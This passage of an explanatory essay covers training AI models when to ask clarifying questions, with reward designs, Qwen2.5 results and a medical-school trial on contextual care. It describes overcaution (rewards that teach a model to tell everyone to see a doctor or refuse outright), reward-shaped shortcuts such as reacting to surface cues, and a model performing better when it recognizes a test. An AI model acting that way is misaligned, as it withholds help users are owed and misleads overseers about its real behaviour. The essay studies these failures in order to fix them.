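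*Clarification as Supervision* (2025) penalizes clarification in a system where one model describes an image and another answers questions about it. A correct answer earns 1 without a clarification and 0.7 with one, while a wrong answer earns 0. In the sore knee example, this reward would teach a model not to ask. Recommending ibuprofen at once is right for 95% of users and earns 0.95 on average, whereas asking first earns at most 0.7. Asking would become the better policy if recommending ibuprofen to one of the other 5% scored below −5. At −10, for example, answering at once would average 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

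*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes a reward that counts question quality only when the final answer is correct. Direct answers should fail when information is missing, which teaches the model to ask. This works when the missing fact usually changes the answer, but if it rarely does, direct answers usually succeed and the model learns not to ask.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward asking directly. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on questions about financial tables, using labels that marked each question as ambiguous or clear:

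| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

A second reward measures how useful the user's reply was. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the gain is:

ln P(correct answer | with reply) − ln P(correct answer | without reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. A vague question produces little gain. In one example, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to ask questions replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then gave the correct figure.

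These are the results on 1,952 questions. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1:

| Version | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Trained with both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Trained without the reward for useful replies | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
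| Trained without the reward for deciding when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

Prompting alone made the model ask more often when the question was clear. Both rewards contributed to the improvement, but each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

The trained model still produced too many clarifying questions. About 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous, so in a set of 1,000, the model would respond with a clarifying question to about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. This means 61% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. It produced them much less often on two sets of general trivia questions, at 5.6% and 9.4%.

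This may not work for contextual errors, mainly because the ambiguities here are visible. If a table covers two years, a model can see that the question needs to specify one. But "My knee hurts. What should I take?" looks complete, and a model needs medical knowledge to see that the answer depends on information the user hasn't given. The simulated user, GPT-4o, also knew the intended question and cooperated, which many real users would not do.

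Training of this kind can also help models complete whole tasks. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for when and what it asked raised its success rate on a set of task-oriented conversations from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%.

Checking a fact can be better for an agent than asking the user about it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to ask questions about software tasks. A judge model tests each question for redundancy by first trying to answer it from the context already supplied. A developer could extend this test to questions the agent can answer by looking something up. PocketOS's agent could then get a higher reward for checking which environments used the volume than for asking the user. It would still have to ask permission before deleting anything.

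### Needless refusals and surface cues

If a reward penalizes harmful advice but not unhelpfulness, a model can easily score well by telling everyone to see a doctor. In the example of 1,000 sore knees, that policy misses no exceptions but withholds good advice from 950 people. Askell and colleagues reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

Reward models can make a model's judgment about appropriateness worse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares ways of handling risky requests and finds that reward models often scored partial answers lowest, although users preferred them to other ways of refusing. Training on such scores could push a model to refuse outright instead of saying "many adults can take ibuprofen, but not with a blood thinner". The reward models' scores did change with the user's stated motive, but different reward models scored different responses highest.

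Models can also learn cues that usually accompany a deciding fact. Suppose 98% of the training messages that mention warfarin come from people who take it. A model that reacts to the word alone is correct on 98% of those messages, so rewarding correct answers does little to teach it to identify who takes the drug. The training set therefore needs the same kinds of controls as a test, such as "My father takes warfarin", along with messages from people who take the drug but call it something else, such as "I take Coumadin". Giving these cases more weight in training than their natural frequency would reduce the reward for relying on the word.

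### A four-hour course for medical students

Medical educators have faced a similar problem in training people. *An educational intervention for contextualizing patient care* (Schwartz, Weiner and Harris, 2010), a trial published in *JAMA*, tested whether a short course could teach students to ask about patients' circumstances.

Fourth-year medical students at two sites either took a four-hour course or did not, with only quasi-random assignment. Each student then saw four actors playing patients. One played a man with diabetes who had nearly fainted twice after a doctor raised his insulin dose. In some versions he remarked, "It's hard for me to keep numbers straight." He had a cognitive disability and had recently left a community where people helped him, so a good plan had to address how he would manage his injections.

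Tactical Medicine's *What is contextualizing patient care* gives these results for patients with a contextual problem:

| | Course | No course |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the patient's circumstances | 90% | 62% |
| Made a plan that fitted them | 69% | 22% |

The course did not change how students handled biomedical problems, which suggests it taught a specific skill and not just general thoroughness. Of the 189 students who agreed to take part, only 124 completed the assessment. A worst-case analysis assumed that the course had not helped the missing students in the course group. The differences then shrank to 82% against 60% for asking and 55% against 22% for planning, but remained statistically significant.

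Without the course, most students asked, but few made a suitable plan. Even if every suitable plan came from a student who had asked, only about a third of those who asked used what they learned (22 ÷ 62), compared with about three quarters after the course (69 ÷ 90). A model rewarded only for asking could end up like the untrained students, so training also has to reward changing the recommendation when the reply requires it.

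The trial doesn't show that a model could learn this from as little teaching. The students already knew a great deal about illness, money and families, and the course may mainly have reminded them to use that knowledge. Success with actors also doesn't guarantee success in practice. Weiner reports that a later study found the same improvement in resident doctors when they knew someone was observing them. But with real patients who carried hidden recorders, the trained doctors did no better than untrained colleagues. A model trained and tested on simulated users could have the same problem, particularly if it can recognize a test.

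Feedback on real visits worked better. Patients recorded their appointments, trained coders checked whether the doctor had picked up on the patient's circumstances, and the doctors then reviewed examples of their own successes and mistakes. In one group practice, the share of care plans that took those circumstances into account rose from 54% to 88%, although Weiner writes that such programmes usually level off at 70–80%. Similarly, a developer could ask users who agree to share their conversations what facts the model missed, then add those cases to its training.
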